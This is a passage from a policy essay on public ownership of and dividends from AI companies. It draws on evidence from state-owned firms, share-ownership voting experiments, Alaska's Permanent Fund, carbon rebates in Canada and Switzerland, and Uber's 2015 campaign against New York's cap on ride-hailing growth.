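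The findings apply more directly to the critics' own proposal. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that both companies should become public agencies if they fail financially. This is consistent with their objection to the fund, since the agencies would have no private shareholders and no duty to make a profit. But regulators would be dealing with fellow officials who ran an important public service, which is the situation Konisky and Teodoro studied.

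Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson found a more favourable pattern in water pollution. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, from the Institute for Policy & Social Research, describes their study of 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, while action against private facilities had no significant effect. Regulators also penalised municipal sewage plants more often than private facilities, though the plants released more illegal pollution. Other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, received less attention from regulators than private ones but also polluted less.

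These results weaken an older piece of evidence that public bodies comply less. Davies and Probst reported in *Regulating Government* that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. But governments owned 71% of all major facilities in Earnhart and Jacobson's sample, so that share is about what one would expect if ownership made no difference.

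### Telephone companies and Norwegian oil

Some governments have acted against the value of shares they still owned. In 1997, a German minister's announcement on access charges hurt Deutsche Telekom's share price while the state was still its largest shareholder. In 1989, the British regulator tightened British Telecom's price cap while the government still owned a large block of its shares. Both were listed companies with public and private owners, so they resemble a partly public AI company much more closely than a sewage plant does. The regulators might have been even tougher if the state had owned no shares, but public ownership didn't stop them from acting. It probably helped them that almost every voter had a phone bill.

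Both sides cite Norway as evidence. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each citizen, by Zuckerman's figures. Wilkins and Tucker note that the fund votes to limit executives' pay, and that the government has told it to press all of the more than 7,000 companies it invests in to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Nolan (2026) reports in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that in June 2026 the fund backed investors who wanted Alphabet, Google's parent company, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Nathan Sanders and Schneier reply that the fund's large holdings in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener, and that dependence on oil has held back Norway's own climate policy. Zuckerman adds that Norway still licenses oil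 production in the Arctic.

These claims are compatible, because they concern different companies. The fund invests around the world, mostly in businesses that Norway barely regulates, and it owns so many that it can put pressure on one of them without risking much of its income. The Norwegian state both regulates its own oil fields and benefits greatly from them, and it has kept issuing licences. An American fund that held half of America's AI companies would put the US government in a position like Norway's with its oil.

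Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil and gas since 1991, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a government will regulate companies it partly owns. The state receives the tax, so it can discourage pollution and still collect money from the industry, whereas a ban on new drilling would bring in nothing. Likewise, if an American fund owned half of an AI company, a $1 billion fine would cost the fund about $500 million but bring the Treasury $1 billion. A rule that delayed a product and cost the company $1 billion would leave the public $500 million poorer. A government with shares may therefore be willing to tax and fine a company, but much less willing to slow it down or ban what it sells.

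### Safeguards

Supporters of Sanders's bill rely on an independent commission to manage the shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it with the Federal Reserve and also count on the bill's conflict-of-interest rules. Independence may stop a president from using the shares to reward friends, but the commission would still have its own interest in keeping the fund valuable. No American body has tried to manage half of an industry. Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that managers of public pension funds already put returns first because they have a legal duty to. A commission would need a different duty that let it accept lower returns to prevent harm.

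Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to supervise how officials vote the shares, as it supervises regulators. This would make the votes more democratic but not necessarily stricter on companies. For example, they mention a bill in Alaska's legislature that would direct the state's wealth fund to oppose sustainability standards.

Gans would limit how much of a company the state may own, and would make the state pay at least what the shares would be worth if it owned none. The minimum price removes the state's incentive to threaten a company to get cheap shares. It would also rule out a donation of shares like the one OpenAI has discussed.

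The critics would rather governments raise money from AI and gain control over it by separate means. Nathan Sanders and Schneier suggest taxing data centres' energy use or the text that AI models process, and having governments build public AI models to compete with private ones. They cite Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, but admit it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models. A tax wouldn't necessarily stop governments from depending on the companies' money. The tobacco states owned no shares, but an annual payment was enough to make 37 of them help Philip Morris.

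A golden share gives the state a veto over certain decisions without a large claim on profits. The Roosevelt Institute's *Take Equity Stakes for Public Purposes* reports that the British government used golden shares to keep a veto over mergers at companies it had privatised, and cautions that American company law would make European methods hard to copy. Golden shares would appeal to citizens who want companies restrained, but they would give those citizens no dividend and so would be useless for the stakeholding strategy.

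Governments can also assign regulation to an agency that doesn't manage the shares. The two telephone cases suggest that regulators can then hurt a company the state partly owns. But a legislature can still overrule them. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, wanted to finish the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. Konisky and Teodoro recount that it lost a series of administrative and court battles, then got an exemption from Congress.

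## Does owning shares change how people vote?

*How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) cites a survey in which 66% of American investors wanted a lower tax on capital gains, compared with 46% of non-investors. This doesn't show that owning shares changed anyone's mind, because people who already like markets are more likely to buy shares. *Stock market aversion?* (Kaustia and Torstila, 2011) found that a moderate left-wing voter in Finland was 17% to 20% less likely to own shares than a moderate right-wing voter, even after adjusting for income, wealth and education. The best evidence therefore comes from people who received shares by chance or without choosing to invest.

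Owning shares might make people more supportive of markets in general, change which party they vote for, or lead them to defend a particular company against a particular rule. The third effect matters most to an automation company, but the main studies measured the first two.

### Experiments with free shares

Six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, began an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before. They randomly offered 1,036 of them financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The larger sum was slightly more than the average daily wage. The other 309 formed a control group. Most people offered assets got shares or index funds from Israel or the Palestinian Authority, and the rest got vouchers to buy an index fund. For up to seven weeks, recipients could trade as much as a tenth of their holdings each week, and they lost that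 tenth if they made no decision.

Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't guess the study's purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This seems to have worked, since only eight participants mentioned politics when asked what the study could teach researchers.

Left and right in Israel are divided mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, with left-wing parties more willing to negotiate. Left-wing parties won 30.9% of the votes in the group that was offered assets and 24.8% in the control group, while right-wing parties won 31.2% and 35.8%. Controlling for participants' 2013 votes and other differences barely changed these gaps, although the fall in the right-wing vote was only marginally statistically significant. The share of centrists, who change their votes more easily, was about twice as high in the sample as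 in the electorate. After a correction for this, the left gained 4.3 percentage points and the right lost 5.1. A year later, Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the participants, and those from the asset group were still 4.9 points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

Peace talks tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so participants might have voted simply to make their shares more valuable. To test this, Jha and Shayo made a third of the asset group cash out the weekend before the election. Their votes shifted at least as much as those of participants who still held shares. The $50 portfolios also had almost as much effect as the $100 ones.

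Participants seem to have changed their views of the country's interests more than of their own. People in the asset group expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy than the control group did, but they didn't expect to gain more from it personally. They also read more financial news, although they knew no more than the control group about the parties' platforms. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Greater attention to the economy and higher expectations of peace explain only about 30% of the rise in support for concessions.

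This fits poorly with Biais and Perotti's theory, in which only a large holding changes the median voter's choice. These voters responded to $50. Jha and Shayo accept that bigger holdings might also give people a financial motive. But if small holdings work by drawing attention to the economy, a company could give away much less than the theory implies. It would also have less control over the result, because shareholders who think about the whole economy may decide that a rule is good for the economy.

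The experiment had no visible effect on the votes of Jewish settlers in the West Bank, who had an unusually large personal interest in the conflict. This is weak evidence because the sample included only about 100 of them, but it fits the common-sense view that a small financial stake won't win over people who stand to lose a lot, such as workers who expect a machine to take their jobs.

### Do small investors turn against regulation?

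Margalit and Shayo, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, ran a similar experiment in England in 2016 that focused on economic views. It had 2,703 participants, and about 60% of them had never invested in the stock market. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups:

- 1,560 people received £50 to invest in real companies, such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, over six weeks.
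- 311 people made the same choices with pretend money.
- 312 people received £50 to invest in assets that rose and fell with the ratings of American baseball teams.
- 520 people invested nothing.

In a study by Margalit and Shayo, people who invested real money in companies moved to the right on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift equalled 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, according to the researchers' own summary for VoxEU, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. It was larger among left-wing voters, and it mostly persisted a year later across all the investing groups. How well people's investments had done made little difference.

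They also moved to the right on taxes and market regulation, which is the most encouraging result here for an automation company. They were 7.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to support letting people invest their National Insurance contributions, which help to pay for state pensions, in the stock market. Their views on spending for the unemployed didn't change. This suggests that shares affected people's views of markets more than their views of what the government owes people who lose their jobs.

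Margalit and Shayo found no significant effect from pretend money or baseball, and concluded that investing changes people's values only when it involves real companies. They may be right, but the figures in their 2017 draft are not enough to show it. The pretend-money group was only a fifth the size of the main group, and its estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the main group's.

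The Israeli experiment gives less support to the idea that shareholders turn against government. Jha and Shayo asked about inequality, privatisation, help for the poor and the tax on stock market gains, and found no significant change overall. Both groups gave much the same answers even about the tax on gains, which affects shareholders directly. Israelis who hadn't traded recently did move slightly to the right on economic policy, but the shift narrowly missed statistical significance. Since most of the English participants had never invested, the results of the two experiments may be more similar than they look.

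Both experiments pushed people to pay attention by taking away a tenth of their money for every week they skipped. Even so, 28% of the English participants who were offered investments never made one. The sums were close to each American's $125 share of the 5% stake that OpenAI has discussed. But someone whose $125 sat in a public fund would have nothing to decide each week and little reason to check a share price. A cash dividend would give them even less reason, and a child's Trump Account could easily go unnoticed for years. If attention produced most of the effect, stakes like these would probably have much less effect than the experiments suggest.

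### Customers who became shareholders

Evidence from Finland covers people who were free to ignore their shares. In the early 1990s, a Finnish household that wanted a landline generally had to buy a certificate of membership in the local telephone company. These companies were mutuals, owned by their customers. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 mutuals became ordinary companies listed on the stock market and converted their customers' certificates into shares. The three had over 400,000 customer-owners, about 120,000 of whom had never held listed shares before. One certificate became shares worth €3,088 in Helsinki, but only €262 in the area where they were worth least.

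Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013) used these conversions to study voting in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*. The new shareholders had bought their certificates to get a telephone, so a liking for the stock market can't explain why they owned shares. They also owned the same part of the same company before and after the conversion, which makes it easier to separate the effect of holding shares from the effect of becoming richer.

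Kaustia and colleagues compared how voting changed in the three companies' areas with how it changed in the rest of Finland, allowing for differences in wealth, income, education, age and several other factors. An area might already have been moving to the right, so they also compared each one with places that had similar levels of right-wing support, and similar trends, before the conversions.

The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* reports that the right-of-centre share of the vote rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points as a result. This is a fairly large effect, given that share ownership among residents grew by about eight points more in these areas than elsewhere between 1995 and 2003. In a town of 1,000 people where 500 vote, that would mean 80 extra shareholders and between 9 and 14 extra right-of-centre votes, or one vote for every six to nine new shareholders.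 Some of those votes may have come from people who would not otherwise have voted, since Kaustia and colleagues found some evidence that share ownership raised turnout.

Money again seems to explain little of the shift. The conversion gave shareholders a slightly stronger reason to want lower taxes, but Kaustia and colleagues estimated that a tax cut of one percentage point would have earned shareholders only about 60 cents more a year. Between 75% and 85% of recipients still had their shares after three years, and areas where more people sold didn't reliably vote differently from areas where fewer did. Kaustia and colleagues suggest that owning shares led people to look at political questions as an investor would. Jha and Shayo give a similar explanation for their results, but the shareholders in this study didn't have to trade every week.

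The Finnish evidence has two weaknesses that the experiments don't. Only three companies converted, and the areas they served, including the capital, were richer and more urban than the rest of the country, so something else could have moved those areas to the right in the late 1990s. The comparison with places on similar earlier trends makes this less likely. The election results also cover whole postcodes, so they can't show whether the new shareholders were the ones who changed their votes.

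### Mass privatisation in Britain and Czechia

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government tried something like the stakeholding strategy on a national scale in the 1980s. Under the banner of "popular capitalism", Conservatives hoped that selling shares in state companies to ordinary people would give them a stake in the market and turn Labour voters into Conservative ones (UnHerd, 2019).

The government sold the shares cheaply. Gratton-Lavoie, in *Privatization, Diffusion of Share Ownership, and Politics*, gives these figures for the two best-known sales:

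| | British Telecom | British Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 1984 | December 1986 |
| Part of the company sold | 50.2% | 100% |
| Underpricing, measured on the first day of trading | 33% | 9.2% |
| Shares investors applied for, compared with shares on offer | 5 times | 4 times |

The number of British people who owned shares rose from about 3 million in 1979 to over 8 million by 1987, according to UnHerd. But many of the smaller investors wanted a quick profit, and relatively few became keen on buying shares.

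Privatisation became less popular as the government sold more companies. Support for it was nearly 40% in 1979, according to *Privatization, Share Ownership and Voting* (1995), and support for further sales was down to 30% by the 1987 election, after the British Telecom and British Gas sales. In a 1989 survey of 828 people, fewer than a quarter supported the government's privatisation policies and 57% opposed them. That December, the government sold ten water companies at discounts of 31% to 57%. In a second survey, eighteen months after the first, 52% were still opposed.

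Even so, *Privatization, Share Ownership and Voting* reports that it was Labour that lost votes over privatisation. People may have judged future sales differently from past ones. A voter could object to selling the water companies and still not want a Labour government to take back their British Telecom shares. If so, a stake may be better at protecting an existing arrangement than at winning support for extending it.

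The Conservatives' gains were probably modest. If Britain's 5 million new shareholders had responded as strongly as the Finnish ones, the party would have gained roughly 550,000 to 830,000 votes. That could decide a close election, but the estimate is probably too high. The British had to choose to buy their shares, so many of the buyers must have been Conservatives already.

In the early 1990s, Czechia's government let citizens use vouchers to acquire shares in state companies, and the vast majority of the population took part, according to Project Syndicate. Participants had to choose which companies or investment funds to put their vouchers into, which gave them a reason to learn about the market.

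*A Spoonful of Sugar* (Earle and Gehlbach, 2002) analysed a 1996 survey of 1,459 Czechs. People who had taken part in voucher privatisation and kept their shares were more favourable to economic reform, but taking part made little difference by itself. An earlier version of the research, *Mass Privatization, Distributive Politics, and Popular Support for Reform* (Earle, Gehlbach and colleagues, 1997), describes three ways the vouchers might have changed people's views. Recipients might want to protect their new property, feel grateful to the government, or understand markets better after taking part. Gratitude and anything learned from choosing shares should also have affected people who sold them, so the survey seems to favour the first explanation, self-interest.

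However, the Czechs chose whether to sell their shares, and those who trusted the reforms had more reason to keep them. Keepers and sellers may therefore have differed before anyone received a voucher. In the Israeli experiment, participants chosen at random had to sell before the election, and selling didn't weaken the effect. This makes the self-interest explanation of the Czech results less convincing.

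Earle and colleagues also found a weak tendency for workers in privatised firms to oppose the reforms. They suggest that workers who go through painful restructuring may see themselves as victims of private ownership. An automation company that gave shares to the whole population could expect a similar reaction from the people whose work it replaced.

### From liking markets to defending a company

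None of these researchers tested whether shareholders would oppose a particular rule to protect a particular company, but some details of the two experiments suggest that small stakes don't create much loyalty of this kind. In England, some participants received shares in British companies and others in American or European ones. If people wanted to protect their own shares, those with British shares should have cared more about British taxes and regulation. But the results were very similar in all three groups, according to Margalit and Shayo's draft.

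The Israeli experiment shows that people can learn which policies affect their own shares. Participants with Palestinian assets were 40 percentage points more likely than those with Israeli assets to say that peaceful relations were the main influence on their assets' value. But their votes didn't move further to the left. Jha and Shayo point out that these participants were less engaged and that their assets performed worse, either of which could have hidden a stronger effect.

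Britain's Labour government taxed the privatised utilities even though they had millions of small shareholders. Labour promised the one-off tax before the 1997 election, won by a landslide, and introduced it within months. It defended the tax partly by arguing that the Conservatives had sold the companies too cheaply, so the discount that was supposed to win them political protection became an argument for taxing them. Most voters paid utility bills but owned no shares in the companies, so the tax might have faced more resistance if ownership had been wider.

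A falling share price could also weaken any goodwill a stake creates. Margalit and Shayo cite research by Barabas on proposals to let Americans invest some of their Social Security contributions, which fund public pensions, in the stock market. Support for the proposals rose when share prices went up, and dropped more sharply when prices went down. If an AI company gave away shares near the top of a boom, the new shareholders might later blame it for their losses.

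Researchers could test the stakeholding strategy much more directly by randomly giving people $125 in shares of one AI company, $125 in an index fund, or $125 in cash. Some months later, they could ask everyone to sign a petition against a rule that would hurt the company but protect certain workers. If the company's shareholders signed more often than people with the index fund, the stake would have created some loyalty to the company itself. If both groups of investors signed equally often, but more often than people with cash, shares would only have made them friendlier to business in general. A company could get that benefit when people own shares in other companies, without giving away any of its own.

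## Do people who receive dividends defend the payer or the payment?

People who receive a dividend may fight to keep it without caring much about the company whose profits pay for it. They might even want to tax that company more so that their cheque grows. Alaska is the best place to check this, because it has paid residents a dividend from its oil wealth since 1982 and later asked them to vote on oil taxes. Several of the AI plans borrow from Alaska's example.

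Political scientists use "policy feedback" to mean the way a programme changes later politics, for instance by creating recipients who vote to keep it. People are most likely to defend a programme when they notice the benefit, know where it comes from, and can see that something threatens it.

### How Alaskan oil becomes a dividend

Companies that extract oil from Alaska's state land pay the state royalties, which are a share of the oil's value. A constitutional amendment requires at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and rents to go into the Permanent Fund, and bars the legislature from spending the fund's principal, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*. The fund's first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages it. The fund now invests in shares, bonds and property,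 and had grown to $91.9 billion by 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026).

The legislature can spend the fund's earnings. In 1980 it decided to give part of them to residents, and they received the first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. For decades a formula divided roughly half of the fund's average income over five years equally among eligible residents.

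The dividend therefore depends much more on the fund's investments than on what oil companies earn in a given year. Suppose a fall in oil production reduces the state's royalties by $200 million a year. The fund gets $50 million less. If the state spends 5% of the fund's value each year, it has $2.5 million less to spend the next year, or about $4 for each of 600,000 recipients. The state budget, which also receives taxes on oil production, loses the other $150 million. That loss can hurt the dividend more, because legislators may take money from the dividend to fill the gap.

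Governor Jay Hammond, a Republican, wanted the dividend partly to build a constituency that would protect the fund, Clem Tillion, one of his allies in the legislature, recalled in KTOO's *Alaska, Inc*. Hammond also argued for saving for rainy days in a newspaper column before the 1976 vote, and Cole's *Bull feathers, Jay Hammond and the purpose of the Permanent Fund* cites a history that found his statements about the fund's purpose inconsistent. But he was worried about politicians spending the money, and wasn't trying to recruit defenders for the oil companies.

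### The constituency at work

Hammond's constituency voted in large numbers in 1999, when the state held an advisory vote on using part of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. As the Alaska Legislature set it out, the plan guaranteed everyone a dividend of at least $1,700 in both 1999 and 2000. The dividend would then drop to about $1,340, an initial loss of around $360 a year, and grow with the fund.

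Alaska's Democratic governor and most members of its Republican-controlled legislature endorsed the 1999 plan to use Permanent Fund money to balance the state budget, according to Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. *Strange bedfellows start campaigning on advisory vote* (Elton, 1999) listed some former governors and the business community among its supporters. Voters rejected it by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83% to 17%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*. The result fits Olson's distinction between voting and campaigning well, because people only had to vote to defend the dividend, and the ballot question made the threat to it obvious.

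Politicians then left the dividend alone until 2016, when oil prices had collapsed and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of its funding, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Halford (2017), in *Alaskans have a right to consent to PFD and fund changes*, explained that some of the people who had helped Hammond create the fund joined the Permanent Fund Defenders, a group that campaigned for the full dividend. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the old payments. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, a hostile newspaper column, attributes both of Dunleavy's victories to his putting the dividend above everything else, including schools.

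Yet the full dividend never came back. A 2018 law lets the state spend about 5% of the fund's value each year on dividends and public services combined, and legislators decide the split. In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for $1,000 each plus $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Persily says candidates who promise a "full" dividend mean more than $3,000.

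The fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Its latest yearly transfer was $3.8 billion, and a $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people uses less than a sixth of that. The rest pays for services that Alaskans would otherwise have to give up or cover with new taxes, so every increase in the dividend competes with spending on schools and roads. Recipients have won elections on the issue but haven't got the state to restore the old amount.

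In *How does the PFD belong to you?*, a legislator's defence of the dividend, McCabe warns that cutting it will disarm the "militant ring" protecting the fund, and that politicians will try to take the fund next. So far they haven't. The constitution protects the principal, and the government has its own reason to protect the fund because it depends on it for most of its flexible revenue.

### Two votes on oil taxes

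In 2013 Alaska's legislature replaced an oil tax whose rate rose with profits, up to 50%, with a flat 35% tax and a credit for each barrel. Opponents forced a 2014 referendum on repealing the change. In 2020 another campaign tried to raise taxes on three large oil fields. The figures below come from Ballotpedia's *Alaska Oil Tax Cuts Veto Referendum, Ballot Measure 1 (August 2014)* and *Alaska Ballot Measure 1, North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)*.

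| | August 2014 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a yes vote | Restore the old, higher tax | Raise taxes on three large fields |
| Yes | 47.3% | 42.1% |
| No | 52.7% | 57.9% |
| Money raised for yes | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Money raised for no | $14.2 million | $20.9 million |

The oil companies won both times, which could suggest that people who receive an oil dividend protect the industry. But a higher tax might well have helped the dividend, at least for a few years. Supporters of the 2020 measure said it would raise $1 billion a year. If the state had paid it all out, each of 600,000 recipients would have received more than $1,600. The real sum would probably have been smaller. Anchorage Daily News' *Oil tax initiative fails* (2020) reported that with oil prices low, the measure wasn't expected to close a deficit of about $900 million.

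Both campaigns in 2020 claimed to be protecting the dividend. Supporters of higher oil taxes argued that it was sustainable only if Alaska got a fair share of its oil. Three Republican legislators replied that higher taxes would discourage investment and eventually shrink oil revenue, putting the dividend "at tremendous risk". In 2014, supporters of repeal, including Hammond's widow, Bella, had dismissed a similar warning as a myth. Alaskans clearly cared about their dividend, but it gave them no obvious reason to side with the oil companies.

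Oil jobs seem to have mattered more than the dividend, which is the same in every part of Alaska and so can't explain why regions voted differently. In 2014 opposition to repeal was strongest in Anchorage, the Mat-Su area north of it, and the Kenai-Soldotna area, according to *Ballot Proposition 1 fails*. Oil companies have offices in Anchorage, and Kenai has its own oil and gas industry. Fairbanks and much of the southeastern coast voted for repeal. Five of the six districts around Fairbanks did so, according to Nelson (2014) in *SB 21 recall defeated*.

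Party loyalty makes these results harder to interpret. In a poll just before the vote, Democrats supported repeal by 65% to 22%, while Republicans opposed it by 63% to 23%. Mat-Su is strongly Republican, so it might have voted the same way with fewer oil workers.

Advertising must have helped the companies too, but a larger fundraising advantage didn't bring a larger win. In 2014 they and their allies raised about $29 for every $1 on the other side and won by five points. In 2020 they raised about $13 for every $1 and won by nearly 16 points. The economy may explain some of the difference, because the industry had lost thousands of jobs in 2020 and opponents of the tax said oil supported over a quarter of Alaska's jobs and wages. About 345,000 people voted in 2020, compared with 189,000 in 2014, so the electorates also differed.

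The influence of jobs is hard to separate from that of advertising, because much of the advertising was about jobs and investment. A spokesman for the no campaign told the Peninsula Clarion that it concentrated on declining production in 2014, and the Star Tribune reported that Governor Sean Parnell had warned of oil jobs moving to North Dakota. Most plausibly, many Alaskans already worried about the oil economy, and the companies paid for advertising that kept reminding them of it. The dividend looks like the weakest of the three explanations, although nobody seems to have tested them on individual voters.

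Bill Wielechowski, a state senator who helped write the 2020 measure, attributed its defeat to opposition from Doyon and other Alaska Native corporations. He said early polls were close and opinion moved after the corporations came out against the tax. Alaska Natives own these corporations, which Congress created in 1971, and a subsidiary of Doyon drills for oil companies. In 2014, too, some rural communities where Native corporations had campaigned surprised observers by voting against repeal.

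This is Alaska's closest example of the stakeholding strategy working as a company would hope. A Native corporation has local shareholders, gets some of its income directly from the oil industry, and can organise a campaign. The Permanent Fund pays residents a dividend but doesn't campaign for oil companies. However, industry advertisements spread the Native corporations' message, so oil companies' money contributed to the effect.

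### Alaska in 2026

In July 2026 Alaskan legislators tried to make Hilcorp, a large oil and gas producer, pay the state's corporate income tax by adding the change to a bill meant to help build a gas pipeline. Governor Dunleavy rejected the change, according to Stone's *Dunleavy, rejecting corporate tax change, calls third Alaska LNG special session* (2026), and the state's House of Representatives narrowly voted the tax down. *House Republicans block poison pill income tax, protect Alaska’s private sector* (Alaska Native News, 2026) gives the Republicans' account, that they were defending the pipeline and private business.

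The question came up again in October, in a debate between the candidates to succeed Dunleavy. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, wanted Hilcorp to pay the tax and favoured a dividend the state could sustain, while Bernadette Wilson, a Republican endorsed by Trump, wanted the old formula to set the amount (Davis, 2026, *Recap*). Kreiss-Tomkins won with 50.8% of the vote to Wilson's 28.1%, and two other Republicans took most of the rest (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*).

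Democrats did well across the country that day, which Bickerton attributes to the cost of living and the war in Iran, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of Hilcorp. But promising to tax an oil producer evidently didn't ruin a candidate's chances in a state where almost everyone receives an oil dividend.

### Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland

Canada and Switzerland tried to make carbon taxes popular by returning much of the money to residents. Unlike Alaskans, who know about their dividend, many of these residents never noticed the payments. *Limited evidence that carbon tax rebates have increased public support* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) found little sign that the payments had increased support for the taxes.

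Canada's national government began charging for carbon emissions in 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. It returned the money through an income tax credit, and about 80% of households got back more than they paid. Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. After the first rebates, only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. The average estimate of the rebate was Can$149 in Ontario, where the true average was Can$217, and Can$268 in Saskatchewan, where it was Can$444.

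In Ontario, support for carbon pricing ended within two points of where it started, while in Saskatchewan it rose five points, but only to 32%. The party people supported predicted their views much better than the rebate did. In the last survey, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan were in favour, compared with 13% of Conservatives.

Telling people how much they were getting did not make them more supportive of the policy. The researchers took 605 people in the two provinces and showed half of them a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate highlighted. These people revised their estimates of the rebate upwards, but became less likely to think that it covered what the tax cost them, mainly because of a shift among Conservatives. People who already disliked the tax may have compared the precise figure unfavourably with their fuel bills.

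Swiss residents were even less aware. Since 2008 their government has returned carbon tax revenue as a discount on health insurance, worth 5.35 francs a month per person in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 residents that December, 85% didn't know they received it. The researchers asked half the sample to fetch their insurance forms and showed them where the discount appeared. This modestly raised support for the existing tax, but not for increasing it even slightly. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

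Lachapelle's team thought governments could make the payments more visible by posting cheques, according to the Smart Prosperity Institute (2022). Canada was already planning something similar, and from July 2022 it paid the rebate directly, four times a year. This didn't save the consumer charge. The Conservatives campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, cut the charge to zero on his first day in office. The last rebate went out in April. The Liberals, who had introduced the policy, won the election that month, though Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada dominated the campaign.

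Canadians paid for their rebate whenever they bought fuel, so it was a harder test than a dividend from a company's profits would be. Still, households didn't save the policy, even though most of them lost money when it ended. People who receive an automation dividend might similarly weigh it against a higher electricity bill or a lost job, and overestimate or underestimate the net benefit.

### What recipients would defend

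These cases suggest that recipients might not defend a payment unless they notice it, know where it comes from and see what threatens it. The table applies these three conditions to two ways of sharing AI profits.

| Payment | Do people notice it? | What do they trace it to? | When does it look at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Yes | The Permanent Fund | When politicians propose to cut it |
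| Canada's rebate | Many didn't at first | Often nothing, or the tax | When a party promised to abolish the tax |
| Switzerland's rebate | Hardly anyone | Usually nothing | Almost never |
| Dividend from a fund of many AI companies | If it is large and arrives as cash | The fund | When politicians propose to cut it |
| Payment from one AI company | If it is large and arrives as cash | The company | When the company links it to a rule |

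A serious problem with the smaller plans is that people may not notice the payments. If OpenAI's 5% stake were worth $125 a person and paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $6 a year. The Swiss rebate came to 64 francs a year, and most people did not notice it. The $1,000 Sanders promised is about the same as Alaska's dividend and would be much harder to overlook.

Even a large dividend from a fund would probably lead recipients to defend the fund, as in Alaska. They would hardly notice an AI regulation's effect on their payment, but they would easily see the threat from a proposal to spend the fund's income on health care. Millions of people might then be ready to fight over how to divide the money but have no opinion about how to regulate AI.

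Recipients could also decide that the companies should pay more. Suppose the public owns a fraction θ of the AI companies, and the government imposes a one-off tax of T and hands all of it to citizens. The tax also does further damage, D, to the companies' value, perhaps because they cancel investments. Citizens as a group lose money only if:

θ(T + D) > T

If citizens held a 5% stake, a $20 billion tax would leave them better off unless it destroyed more than $380 billion of additional value, or 19 times the tax. With a 50% stake, $20 billion of damage would cancel the gain. Supporters of Alaska's 2020 measure made a version of this argument and lost because voters doubted it or cared more about other things. Like a government with shares, citizens with a stake have more reason to resist a ban than a tax, because only the tax can fund a bigger dividend.

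A company that pays citizens directly could tell them exactly which rule would reduce their next cheque. But this can look like a threat, as Philip Morris found when it warned the American states that it might miss a settlement payment. Legislators also have a good reply, which is to promise that the state will tax the company and keep paying the cheques itself. And the threat works only while people have another payment to lose, so a company that pays its neighbours once, when it builds a project, has nothing to withhold afterwards.

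## Companies that have mobilised their users and workers

A company can also tie citizens' interests to its own without giving them any money. People who use its service every day, or earn a living through it, lose something when a rule restricts the company, and the company can pay to organise them. An app keeps the cost low because the company can write the message, identify each user's representative and contact everyone at once, so nobody has to volunteer to organise. Tapping a button to send the message probably takes so little effort that people disregard it, which would put it below Olson's threshold.

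### Uber in New York

In the summer of 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio and New York's City Council proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies to 1% a year while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber had only about 20,000 of the city's 60,000 for-hire vehicles, according to Fortune (2015). But it had two million members there and was gaining 25,000 a week, according to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015).

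Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app, which showed almost no available cars and linked to a petition against the cap. Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that Uber also offered free rides to a rally at City Hall, and that the mayor and council received 17,000 emails. Uber spent more than $3.2 million on advertisements, according to a figure The Huffington Post cites. In some of the ads, Uber argued that the cap would hurt New Yorkers who weren't white, because taxis sometimes refused to pick them up. Governor Andrew Cuomo took Uber's side.

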